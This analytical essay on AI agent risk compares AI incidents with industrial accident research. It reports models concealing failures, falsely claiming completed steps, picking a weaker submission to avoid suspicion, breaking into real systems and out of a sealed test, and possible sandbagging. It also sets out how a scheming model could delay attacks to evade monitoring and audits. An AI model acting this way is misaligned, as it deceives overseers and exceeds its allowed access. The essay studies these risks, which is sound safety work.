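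Anthropic had real usage data on one kind of misbehaviour, models covering up what they had done. Its monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts from earlier versions of the model, and none from the final version. The company warns that the rate may be higher in other deployments, such as those where the possibility of a cover-up is more obvious. The true rate could also be higher in Claude Code itself, because monitoring can miss cover-ups.

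### How trust widens access

The break-even calculation so far has treated frequency and severity as independent. In practice, seeing fewer failures can lead people to give the model more important work and check it less, which makes the remaining failures more harmful.

It can be sensible to give a more reliable agent more valuable work. Suppose a manager will accept an average loss of $1 per task. If an agent ruins one job in 100, he can give it jobs worth $100. If a better agent ruins one in 1,000, he can give it jobs worth $1,000 for the same average loss. He gets more valuable work done, but each failure costs ten times as much.

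The manager can lose more than he intended if he overestimates the agent's reliability. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks may well complete its next 1,000 without a failure. The manager may then decide that the real rate is one in 10,000 and give it jobs worth $10,000. The average loss would be $10 per task, ten times what he meant to accept, although the agent has not changed. A run of 1,000 tasks without a failure is good evidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, and at that rate the average loss would be $30 per task.

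Anthropic says its staff came to use Mythos Preview broadly because it seemed unusually reliable and well aligned, often with greater affordances and less frequent human interaction than they had allowed earlier models. The *Alignment Risk Update* says the model had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions the report considers, although it did not have permission to manage access controls. Anthropic could not rule out any of the six routes to harm based on limited affordances alone.

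In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic studied how customers use Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can let it approve its own actions. The Decoder reports that new users did this for whole sessions about 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 40 per cent for people who had used it for about 750 sessions.

According to Anthropic's summary of the findings, the longest 0.1 per cent of work stretches also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so greater capability probably doesn't explain all of it. The median stretch stayed at about 45 seconds, so most people's use hardly changed.

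Anthropic thinks the pattern suggests that users' trust grew steadily, but acknowledges that some users may have been changing a default they disliked. The experienced users may also have differed from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who completed 750 sessions in a few months was a very heavy user who might have approved actions automatically from the first week.

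Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. They may have moved from checking every step to stepping in when something looked wrong. That could be a better use of their attention, but it works badly for actions that finish in a second and are hard to undo. The study measures autonomy rather than harm, so it supports the idea that people loosen their control with experience but can't show that this made failures more severe.

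Boredom may lead users to give an AI more access as well as more trust. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. Some users then turn off all permission prompts, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. But a user who approves everything provides little more protection than no user, so turning off the prompts may reduce actual oversight less than the change in permissions suggests.

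### How total risk can fall

A more capable model isn't necessarily more dangerous. The final version of Mythos Preview was presumably about as capable as the versions just before it, but Anthropic believes it misbehaved much less. Among later models, Mythos 5.1 has stronger hacking skills than Mythos 5 but took severely harmful actions in far fewer of Anthropic's simulated incidents. If tasks and access stay the same, an improvement in judgement of that size could easily outweigh a modest gain in capability.

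Better judgement can also make the remaining failures milder, for example if a model checks for a backup before it deletes anything. It is hard to know whether this usually happens. Training may remove the obvious failures first and leave those that look like good work. In early testing, Anthropic found that a version of Mythos Preview sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had not, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs. Anthropic also found that the model's competence made this harder to spot, though still possible.

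A firm does not need to know how severe a new model's failures will be if it can limit the harm they cause. Suppose the old model took a destructive action in 25 per cent of risky tasks, at an average cost of $1,000, so the expected loss was $250 per task. The new model fails in only 0.8 per cent, but it could destroy a database worth $1 million. If every failure did so, the expected loss would be $8,000 per task. With nightly backups that limit the loss from each failure to $5,000, the expected loss would be at most $40 per task, which is still less than with the old model.

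Anthropic used limits of this kind when it released Mythos Preview. It gave the model to a small group of customers instead of the public, and urged them not to use it where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm. It expected auto mode to reduce the risk substantially but not eliminate it.

Monitoring helps most when someone can still repair the damage. Much of Anthropic's internal monitoring is asynchronous, meaning that it examines an agent's actions after they happen. This can shorten the time a bad change stays in place, but it cannot make a secret private again once the agent has published it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) therefore makes separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats.

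### When safety depends on limited capability

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that report in an outside review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low as of July, and the main reason they gave was the models' limited capabilities, not safeguards or good alignment. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

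The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples left out of the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

METR had reached a similar judgement about the industry earlier in the year, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments inside leading developers, but that these would not be highly robust against attempts to shut them down. METR expected that robustness to increase substantially within months.

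If a model cannot carry out a catastrophic plan, nobody needs to know how often it would try. This argument from limited capability works like a limit on hazard energy, but it lasts only until a developer trains a better model or somebody gives the existing one better tools. After that, a record without catastrophes is little evidence that the more capable system is safe, because earlier models would have produced the same record whatever they were inclined to do.

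Limited capability also strengthens the evidence that a model is well aligned. The first claim in Anthropic's August report is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the ability to keep a harmful goal secret. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, sums up the reasoning as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence". If the models are bad at hiding things, the absence of warning signs is reassuring.

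A clean test result can become less reassuring as models get better at hiding their goals. Suppose, as a made-up example, that one model in 20 has a dangerous hidden goal and that testing would reveal it 95 per cent of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance that a given model has such a goal falls from 5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. If a newer model hides its goal so well that testing would reveal it only 20 per cent of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 4 per cent. Greater capability can therefore make a harmful attempt more likely to succeed and also make it harder to tell whether the model would attempt it.

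Anthropic recognises much of this. In April it gave its earlier models' good record less weight than before, because the jump in capability to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between previous releases. The August report lists the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, and that capabilities and propensities change suddenly with scale.

Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in which models broke into real systems during tests. Mythos 5 was responsible for the most worrying of those incidents, and its system card had placed it slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment, so this is not a clear example of risk rising while behaviour improves.

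It may also be hard to tell when a capability limit no longer holds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) examines the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR had much more access for this review and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A developer that relies on limited capability would need to repeat the assessment whenever it trains a stronger model or gives an existing one more access, even if the number of incidents is still falling.

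## Do minor AI incidents predict major ones?

Minor AI incidents are good evidence that a serious one is possible, if the model behaves much the same way whatever the stakes. They are weaker evidence of how often serious ones will happen. A model that misbehaved only when it expected to gain something important might cause no minor incidents. Safety researchers have tested whether minor industrial accidents predict major ones, and their results depend heavily on which minor accidents they count.

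### Seven companies and 27,446 mines

By 2010, some large companies had noticed that their recordable injuries (those serious enough for the official log) were becoming rarer, but serious injuries and deaths were not. *New Findings on Serious Injuries and Fatalities* (Krause, 2010) summarised a study by the safety consultancy BST for seven of its clients, including ExxonMobil, Shell and Maersk.

According to *Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, a fuller account of the study, the researchers drew on 1,028 cases from 2008 and 2009. They judged cases by the harm done and by potential severity, meaning the harm an event could credibly have done. For example, one worker might break a foot by stepping on a rock in the car park, and another might break a foot when a forklift drives over it. The two injuries look the same in the US injury log, but only the second accident could easily have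 killed the worker.

About 21 per cent of reported cases had the potential to kill or seriously injure somebody. The share of lesser injuries with this potential ranged from 10 per cent at one company to 36 per cent at another. A company could therefore prevent most of its minor injuries without preventing any that might have been fatal. In US statistics over ten years, the rate of non-fatal recordable injuries fell by 34 per cent and the rate of deaths by only 12.5 per cent, which is consistent with this.

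The researchers also concluded that serious and minor accidents have different causes. In a sample of 90 cases, 42 per cent of those with serious potential involved a breakdown in life-saving rules, such as those for entering confined spaces, compared with none of the others. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because such rules exist only for work that can kill people, so a breakdown in one will nearly always count as potentially serious.

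A statistical model later sorted 457 cases into the two groups with 78 per cent accuracy. But 319 of them belonged to the serious group, so always guessing "serious" would have been 70 per cent accurate. The study also deliberately left out explosions and fires that killed several people, so it can't show whether minor accidents predict disasters of that kind.

Yorio and Moore, at a research institute within the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had much more data. They followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether the incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next year. At least one miner died in 668 of the mine-years. The table gives the factor by which one extra incident multiplied the odds of a death the following year.

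| One more of these | On its own | Allowing for hours worked and the other types |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury needing only medical treatment | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Every kind of incident in the first column appears to predict deaths, partly because large mines have more incidents of every kind and more deaths. Mines that lost more than 100 working days to injuries in a year had 17 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines that lost none. When Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked, that figure fell to 2.7. An AI developer who doesn't adjust for usage could also overestimate how well minor incidents predict major ones. A model with more users will tend to have more of both, even if the developer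 can learn nothing about the model from the minor ones.

In the second column, events that hurt nobody predicted deaths, while most ordinary injuries did not. This is probably because mines have to report an event that hurt nobody only if it was dangerous, such as an explosion or a fire. About three-quarters of these events were falls of rock from a roof or face. Yorio and Moore offer this explanation as speculation, but it fits the seven-company study well. A roof fall that narrowly misses someone involves as much energy as one that kills, and more than an accident that cuts a finger.

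Yorio and Moore found no fixed ratio between minor and fatal accidents. They still think a mine operator who reduces minor incidents should expect "a decline of an unknown proportion" in severe ones. That goes slightly further than their data. The data show that safer mines had fewer of both, but not what happens when a mine's operator sets out to prevent minor incidents.

Bellamy (2015), who has worked with a Dutch database of investigated accidents, concluded that small accidents can help people prevent big ones of the same hazard type. On that view, a firm can learn about fatal falls from minor falls, and about large chemical leaks from small ones, but not about leaks from falls. Jörgensen (2015) notes that most countries' accident statistics form a rough pyramid, with many minor accidents and few serious ones. But a pyramid that combines all hazards doesn't show which minor accidents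 to study.

### One set of weights

The common cause hypothesis may fit AI better than it fits factories. Two falls at a factory may involve different workers, ladders and supervisors. But if one copy of an AI agent conceals a failed hobby script and another conceals a failed change to a billing system, the same weights produced both incidents. The first did almost no harm, but people also trust the same model with billing systems.

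One trivial case can therefore be strong evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new agent habitually conceals failures. An agent with the habit would conceal a failure once in 100 hobby tasks, and one without it once in 100,000. If the company sees a concealed failure in the first 100 tasks, the chance that the agent has the habit rises from 10 to about 99 per cent. The company should then worry about its billing system, even though nothing has gone wrong there.

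The company still can't work out how many concealed failures on hobby projects to expect for each billing disaster, because that ratio changes with the mix of work. So Heinrich's idea that small and large accidents share a cause could hold for this agent even if his ratio doesn't.

The break-ins of 2026 partly fit this pattern, since milder forms of the same failures had occurred in earlier models and in Mythos 5's training. These minor cases showed the kind of failure that later harmed outsiders, but not how severe it would become. Developers also see many odd minor failures, most with no known serious counterpart, so the right warnings are easier to pick out afterwards than at the time.

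A single model can also have many different tendencies. Mythos 5.1's clean record in Anthropic's simulated programming tasks did not predict how it would behave in the simulated hacking exercises. Bellamy's condition seems to apply here too, but to the type of situation rather than the type of hazard.

The argument also assumes that a model's disposition stays the same as the stakes rise, but it may sometimes improve. Anthropic saw recklessness from the final version of Mythos Preview only when less was at stake. If a model is more careful with important work, its minor incidents will make it look more dangerous than it is.

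A model can take more care with important work only if it recognises that the work is important. Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that real computers were simulated, so a habit of behaving well when the stakes are real might not have protected anyone. A minor incident in a simulated environment can still show what a model will do if it mistakes a real environment for a simulated one.

### A model that waits

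A coherent schemer, meaning a model that deceives people consistently and strategically in pursuit of its own goal, would break the link between minor and major incidents. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the model gains G if a harmful act succeeds and loses L if people catch it and retrain it. If the chance of success is q, the act is worthwhile for the model only when:

q × G > (1 − q) × L, which is the same as q > L ÷ (G + L)

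Suppose L, the model's loss if it is caught, is 100. For a prize worth 1, such as getting out of a tedious task, the model would need a chance of success above 99 per cent. For a prize worth 900, it would need only 10 per cent. It would cheat on small things only when it was almost certain to get away with it, so those cheats would rarely appear in records. The first incident people noticed could therefore be a risky attempt at something very harmful.

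Access can also affect what this model attempts. If a new permission raised the chance of success from 5 to 15 per cent, the model would go from never attempting the larger act to attempting it at every opportunity. Its misbehaviour would suddenly become more frequent and more severe, even though its goal was the same. Real models may not weigh their options so precisely, and a model with other goals too might behave less predictably.

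In its April 2026 risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model might decide that it "cannot afford to risk getting caught". The model might then do nothing, or act only in ways that nobody would notice for many months after its public release. In that case, good behaviour would not be sufficient evidence of alignment, even in high-stakes work.

Anthropic replies that it believes Opus 4.6 and earlier models were not skilled enough at concealment to hide a harmful goal reliably across so much use. A weak model with such a goal would misjudge its chance of success and get caught. Anthropic saw no such failures, so it infers that its training methods tend not to produce dangerous hidden goals. It thinks this is also some evidence about Mythos Preview.

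This argument seems good for goals that the earlier models could have had, but it is weaker for a goal that appears only once a model can plan far ahead. Anthropic's list of possible sources of misalignment includes training that rewards long-term planning, which could in theory lead a model to seek power even if every training task was harmless. An earlier model that planned poorly might never have developed such a goal, in which case there would have been nothing to detect.

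Anthropic therefore relies partly on tests of how well the model can hide things. Mythos Preview sometimes completed a secret side task undetected, even while writing out long reasoning, but its overall success rate was low. Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview on two other tests, which surprised Anthropic. A scheming model might underperform on purpose, but Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview could have done this so neatly without leaving some trace in its reasoning.

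One small incident is directly relevant to scheming. In a test of AI research skills, Mythos Preview had several submissions that scored unfairly well, and it chose a worse-scoring one to look less suspicious. This harmed no one and was seen in only one transcript. But the model was trying to influence what its overseers would think, so the incident is more relevant to the danger of a hidden goal than many careless deletions would be.

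Anthropic has checked whether its audits would catch a model that delays its misbehaviour. Researchers trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked in several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, although audits had caught deliberately misaligned models in all three earlier exercises. Anthropic's monitoring tools did detect it. The researchers had not trained this model to hide what it was doing outside those sessions, so a model that was really scheming might be harder to catch.

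### Would there be a second attack?

Even if a schemer's first attack were serious, it might be a warning of the next. Anthropic argues that Mythos Preview would probably attack several times if it attacked at all, which would give the company more than one chance to detect an attack through monitoring. Anthropic assumes that the model has n good opportunities to attack and takes each one independently with probability p.

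Exactly one attack is most likely when p is 1/n. Even then, when n is large, it happens only about 37 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the model attacks at least twice or not at all.

But that 63 per cent includes a 37 per cent chance of no attack. Of the deployments with at least one attack, 58 per cent have exactly one. After a first attack, a second is more likely than not only if the model averages more than about 1.26 attacks per deployment. If it averaged one attack in ten such deployments, 95 per cent of the deployments with an attack would have only one. The 63 per cent figure does not establish Anthropic's conclusion, which could still be right because the model may be bad at keeping its attack rate that low.

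### Narrow triggers

A misaligned model can also go without minor incidents even if it isn't scheming. Anthropic describes a scale of misalignment that runs from models in which a single misaligned agent influences most of what the model does to models that misbehave occasionally in response to one particular prompt and are otherwise safe. A model with such a narrow trigger may look harmless only because nobody has given it that prompt.

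Anthropic thinks coherent misalignment is generally more dangerous than misbehaviour set off by a narrow trigger. A coherently misaligned model is more likely to be misaligned when its best opportunity comes, and it can take a small step in one session that makes a larger one possible later. Developers are also likely to have penalised any open misbehaviour in training, so whatever survived may be careful or covert. A narrow trigger may never have come up in training, so the misbehaviour it causes could be blatant and easy to spot if it appears.

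Coherent misalignment is also easier to find, because more situations can reveal it. Anthropic therefore treats a clean audit as better evidence against coherent misalignment than against misbehaviour with a narrow trigger, and relies more on trial use inside the company to find narrow triggers. That works only if staff use the model much as later users will. A new tool could trigger behaviour that no earlier user had seen.

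### Misbehaviour without a plan

Much AI misbehaviour doesn't seem to serve any goal. A model may give a sensible answer on one attempt and a bizarre one on the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, compare such failures to industrial accidents, and they measured how much of models' error is of this kind. They used a standard statistical identity:

error = bias² + variance

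Suppose two agents should each order 100 boxes. The first always orders 110. The second orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100. The first agent's error is all bias, because it is wrong in the same way every time. The second agent's error is all variance, because its orders average 100. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

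Researchers gave models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, the same science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually at least 30 times each. When the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their errors came from variance between attempts. Harder questions take longer, which could explain part of this, but the pattern also held within single questions, where longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones and about equally accurate.

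The results for model size were mixed. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more consistent than the smaller models' on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were about as inconsistent or slightly more so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI systems to sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, but think they are less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

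If this is right, much of the usual reasoning about accidents would apply. Random slips happen regardless of a task's importance, so those on trivial tasks are a fair sample. A developer who knew how often an agent slipped in hobby scripts could estimate how often it would slip in billing work of similar length and difficulty. The estimate would probably be too low for longer tasks, since the models in the study were also less accurate on questions that took more reasoning.

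Even if AI agents' errors were random and served no goal, they could be disastrous, and the harm would still depend on the agents' access. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and make a random error once in 100,000 actions, or 10 times a day. If one action in 1,000 could destroy something irreplaceable, an error of that kind happens about once every 100 days. If wider permissions raise the share to one in 20, it happens about once every two days.

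Averaging a model's answers to the same question reduces random error, but this works much better in tests than in real work. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of attempts, which Hägele and colleagues confirmed for up to 32 attempts. An agent can't average repeated attempts at an action such as deleting a customer's records, so its first mistake may be irreversible.

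### The dispute over the "hot mess"

Critics accept some of these measurements but question what they imply about dangerous AI. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a post on the AI risk discussion forum LessWrong, points out that error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency. A model that almost never made a mistake could therefore still score as highly incoherent if its few mistakes were inconsistent. The post also argues that models' consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments, and that the paper rules out deceptive schemers by assumption.

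One of the researchers defended the paper in the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argued that inconsistency clearly rose with intelligence in two of the paper's three main comparisons, and that a scheming AI would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. He also apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written hastily and has since revised.

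The reply about schemers fails if the schemer waits. A schemer that answers a test question honestly all 30 times adds nothing to either bias or variance. If it attacks rarely and at random, its attacks would look like variance. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how models fail at long tasks, but poor evidence about whether a more capable model would scheme. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* goes further and argues that a plausible explanation unrelated to the models could account for the same results.

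Inconsistent failures may also have several causes. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, suggests that an agent may lose track of an instruction it read long ago, fail to check for a danger it could easily have discovered, or understand the situation and still choose badly. The post proposes that researchers tell these apart by repeating the instruction just before the decision, or by giving the agent a way to ask for more information. Any failures that remained would be bad choices.

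Nobody has run that test on the paper's data, but Anthropic did something similar when it re-ran the 2026 break-ins. Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope usually stopped it at first, but the effect soon wore off, which looks like the model losing track of the scope. Stronger evidence that the target was real made almost no difference to how often it went ahead, which looks more like choosing badly. A single incident may involve both kinds of failure.

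The distinction matters for prediction because lost instructions should become more common as tasks get longer, while a bad choice could also appear in a short task. The post predicts that lost instructions explain most of the inconsistency. It also rates this kind of failure as a greater concern than scheming, because companies are rapidly connecting unreliable agents to important systems. On that view, the danger comes from many small failures and from the occasional task in which one thoughtless action is catastrophic.

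### What a record of incidents supports

A safety officer would draw different conclusions from the same record depending on the disposition behind it.

| Disposition | If there are minor incidents | If there are none |
|---|---|---|
| A habit that ignores the stakes | Expect serious cases wherever access is wider | The habit is rare or absent |
| More care when the stakes look high | Serious cases should be rarer, unless the model misjudges the stakes | Probably safe in similar work |
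| Random slips | Expect serious slips in proportion to exposure | Slips are rare in tasks of similar length |
| A narrow trigger | The trigger exists, and others may meet it | Nobody has met the trigger yet |
| Coherent scheming | A caught attempt is strong evidence of a hidden goal | Very little, unless the model is bad at hiding |

An agent might complete 100,000 varied tasks without anyone finding that it concealed a failure. If concealment is a habit and somebody would have noticed it, the agent probably conceals failures in fewer than about 3 in 100,000 tasks. The same record puts no limit on how often a scheming agent would misbehave when it had something large to gain. A developer who has only this record can't tell which kind of agent it has, and one model could have both dispositions.

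If a developer penalises every concealed failure it finds, the number of recorded cases will fall whether the model becomes more honest or better at concealment. The developer could check which has happened by planting failures it already knows about and counting how many the model admits. This would help detect habitual concealment, but a scheming model that recognised the planted failures could admit those and still hide others.

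Minor incidents are stronger evidence of risk than their absence is of safety. A developer that sees a model fake a test result has learned something about what the model might do with more access. If no incidents appear, the developer has good evidence about the model's habits and slips in the kinds of work it has watched, but much weaker evidence about hidden plans or misbehaviour set off by rare triggers.

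### Will small failures serve as warnings?

One contributor to LessWrong has applied Heinrich's law, also called the safety triangle, to AI. He treats it as the basis of safety engineering but says that its exact numbers are unimportant. He imagines AI systems that slowly become more capable without ever being fully aligned. They cause increasingly severe accidents, but people have time to learn from each one and make the next system safer.

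He is unsure how much the comparison can contribute to building safe AI, though he expects it to be useful at least as a "productive mistake". He warns that it may not apply if an AI system improves itself so quickly that nobody gets a chance to correct it. He also thinks that engineering methods may suit fairly predictable AI tools better than powerful agents. These limits are sensible, but even if progress is gradual, the early accidents would also have to come from the same dispositions as the later ones. The seven-company study suggests that minor accidents can easily fall without a matching fall in major ones.

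*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI system able to overpower humanity would not make a clumsy first attempt, so any disaster that people survived would come from a much weaker system. It adds that people might learn the wrong lesson from such a disaster. For example, if a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping with a biological weapon, developers might say the answer was a smarter chatbot that couldn't be tricked.

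The supplement also argues that harm is unlikely to grow in step with capability. An AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Early signs may therefore always look minor, and people may get used to them. The supplement says that models had already lied and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and that people had generally shown little concern, partly because this happened rarely and in contrived situations.

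This part of the argument looks weaker after 2026. None of that year's incidents was a catastrophe, yet Anthropic and AISI both restricted internet access in their tests, and Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models. But these measures mostly restrict tests, and they don't show that governments or companies would slow the development of more capable models.

The two sides also disagree about whether developers understand their systems well enough to learn from a failure. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that AI developers can do nothing comparable, and instead retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. Anthropic's re-runs of the 2026 incidents were more careful than that and identified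 reminders and instructions that would have stopped some of the attacks, but they fell far short of tracing the cause as precisely as NASA did.

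## What could take the place of hazard energy in judging AI severity?

The best available substitute is an estimate of the worst a hostile person could do with an AI agent's access in a particular deployment. Whoever runs the agent has to redo the estimate when the model or its access changes. This is cruder than measuring a height or a voltage, and it works badly for agents with open access to the internet. But it lets people judge an incident by what could have happened. Safety engineers have tried to correct their own reliance on injury counts in the same way.

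### How US utilities repaired their accident classifications

The utilities' trade association, EEI, wanted its members to pool what they learned from accidents that could have killed someone. It brought together 20 safety professionals and found that no two of their companies identified such accidents in the same way. About 80 per cent of the professionals relied on the judgement of their own safety teams. The rest used published lists of dangerous situations that their companies had altered. One list ended with a catch-all entry for any other serious exposure "not described", so an analyst could call almost anything potentially serious.

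The professionals then each classified the same 14 recent incidents. Average agreement was only 64 per cent, where an even split would have been 50. Some had asked whether an event could have caused a serious injury or death, and others had asked whether it probably would have. They also disagreed about whether to take safeguards into account.

With Hallowell's help, the group wrote the Safety Classification and Learning model, which consists of four questions:

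1. Was high energy present?
2. Did the energy escape and reach a worker, or come close?
3. Did anyone suffer a serious injury?
4. Was there a direct control, such as a harness, that works despite human error?

The model counts anything above 500 foot-pounds (about 680 joules) as high energy, well below Hallowell's threshold of 1,500 joules. If high energy reached a worker, no direct control was in place and nobody was seriously hurt, the event counts as a potential serious injury or fatality. One worker fell 10 feet when his ladder slid and only bruised his leg. His fall belongs in that category because only luck spared him a serious injury. Another worker fell 25 feet from the top of a transformer and sprained her wrist. Her fall goes in a less worrying category because her harness caught her.

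The group tested the model on the 40 cases they found hardest, and agreement rose sharply, to above 95 per cent. However, the testers had written the rules and discussed their disagreements after each round. Companies have since submitted more than 14,000 cases. The model's developers warn against using the rate of potentially serious events as a performance score, because a high rate can mean dangerous work or just honest reporting.

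The question about direct controls is easy to apply to AI. Training, rules and warning signs do not count as direct controls, so a line in an agent's prompt telling it not to delete records would not count, but a database login without permission to delete would. The question about high energy is harder to apply, because nobody has a threshold above which a database login counts as high energy.

Analysts using the hazard-energy model are also supposed to avoid what-ifs. They classify a fall by the height of the ladder involved and ignore what would have happened on a taller building. This makes sense for falls, since the next one will probably involve a different worker and ladder. But an AI model involved in an incident may already be doing similar work somewhere more dangerous. A developer could therefore rate each incident twice, once for the place where it happened and once for the most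 dangerous place where the same model does similar work. A dental practice could give only the first rating, because it does not know who else uses the model.

### Is access just energy under another name?

A sceptic could say that capability combined with access is the hazard energy of software, and that the contrast with industry is only a matter of wording. Permission to delete records does no harm until an agent uses it, just as a six-metre drop hurts nobody until someone steps off the edge. In both cases the potential harm exists before the accident and does not depend on the cause.

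An agent's access resembles hazard energy in several ways. A manager can list the agent's logins and tools, as an inspector lists the loads and pressurised pipes on a site. The manager can also reduce that access, for example by lowering a spending limit, and can test a block on deletions by having the agent try to delete a dummy record, much as an electrician tests a circuit before touching it. Apollo Research's advice to start with affordances and permissions depends on all this being possible. Energy is also an imperfect measure of danger, since a few joules of electricity can be more dangerous than hundreds of joules of impact.

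The comparison with energy is weaker when someone tries to add up access. Two falling loads with 1,000 joules each have 2,000 joules in total, but permissions have no common unit and don't add up this way. An agent that can both read a medical practice's patient records and send email can leak every record, but if it can only read the records or only send email, it can't leak any. Money is the obvious candidate for a common unit, but a dollar figure is already an estimate of the outcome, which is what the safety officer hoped to work out from the energy.

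Access also matters more when the model is more capable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how insurers could cover AI agents, states that the length of task coding agents can finish without help has been doubling about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. Task length does not measure harm, but an inspector of AI agents would have to allow for this growth in capability, whereas a crane's lifting capacity does not grow.

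Finally, an agent may look for more access, as OpenAI's models did when they broke out of a sealed test in July 2026. Some industrial hazards also spread, such as a fire that reaches fuel nobody counted, but they do not search for ways to spread. Access therefore resembles energy quite closely for an agent that stays within its permissions, but less so as agents get better at finding ways round them.

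### Imagining a hostile person at the controls

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) deals with the missing unit by combining a physical rating with a thought experiment. An analyst lists the "targets" that an AI system can affect, which in a chemical plant might be a valve, the flow through it and the reaction downstream. The analyst also rates the energy of the surrounding system as low (household appliances and computers), medium (transport, small factories and mines) or high (nuclear power, space travel and some chemical plants).

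The analyst also rates the "knowledge gap", which is large when people use a technology widely before they understand it well. The analyst then uses a table to find how much damage the two ratings imply and whom it could affect. A high-energy system with a large knowledge gap could do catastrophic damage that affects future generations, while a low-energy system with a small gap could do little damage, and only to its operators, other staff and users.

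The analyst estimates the maximum damage from each target by imagining that a hostile human has taken control of the AI component and is trying to do as much harm as possible. Williams and Yampolskiy chose a human because they thought the true worst case would be unimaginably unlikely or would require a superhuman AI. They treat the result as a ceiling and expect nearly all accidents to do far less damage. Of the 92 incidents they reviewed in a public database, only 8 involved malicious intent.

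The ceiling depends heavily on how many further failures the analyst considers. Williams and Yampolskiy give the example of a component that controls cooling in a nuclear plant. One person might say the worst outcome is a lost day of production, because a backup system would take over. Another might assume the backup fails too and the plant loses its core. A third might notice that the containment could also fail, and that a meltdown could harm millions of people. Williams and Yampolskiy accept that the ceiling is very difficult to predict and call it a rough estimate.

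They had trouble estimating the maximum damage even for a robot vacuum cleaner. They put it at about $200, if the robot drove itself down the stairs or knocked over some furniture. Before they finished the paper, a similar robot had tangled itself in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person. They added a footnote admitting that this was worse than they had thought possible.

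The dental practice's agent illustrates the method's uses and limits. Suppose the practice has 4,000 patients and a leak of their records would cost it $100 per patient. With narrow permissions, the agent reads the records and suggests merges to the receptionist. With broad permissions, it can also edit and delete records and send email.

| | Narrow permissions | Broad permissions |
|---|---|---|
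| Worst a hostile person could do | Suggest merging the records of different patients | Corrupt every record and email the originals to strangers |
| When it takes effect | When the receptionist acts on the list | Within minutes |
| Can the practice undo it? | Yes, if someone spots the error before treatment | Records yes, from a backup; emails no |
| Maximum damage | A few hours' work, or an injury if nobody checks | $400,000 for the leak, plus any injuries |
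| Energy level | Low | Low |

Imagining an intruder with each set of permissions leads to very different answers, but the energy rating is the same because both agents run on an office computer. If the analyst decides that AI agents have a large knowledge gap, the table rates both as capable of moderate damage reaching future generations, which makes little sense for a dental practice. The table comes from research on industrial accidents and would be more useful for an AI system that controls a furnace. Williams and Yampolskiy recognise that an AI system confined to social media can damage reputations and the quality of information, but the energy rating does not capture this.

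The imagined intruder also needs updating. In 2021, a hostile human was a stronger opponent than any AI system. Trout and colleagues describe how Claude Mythos Preview and its successors have since found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. For a model that capable, the analyst should probably imagine a team of expert hackers working at the speed of software.

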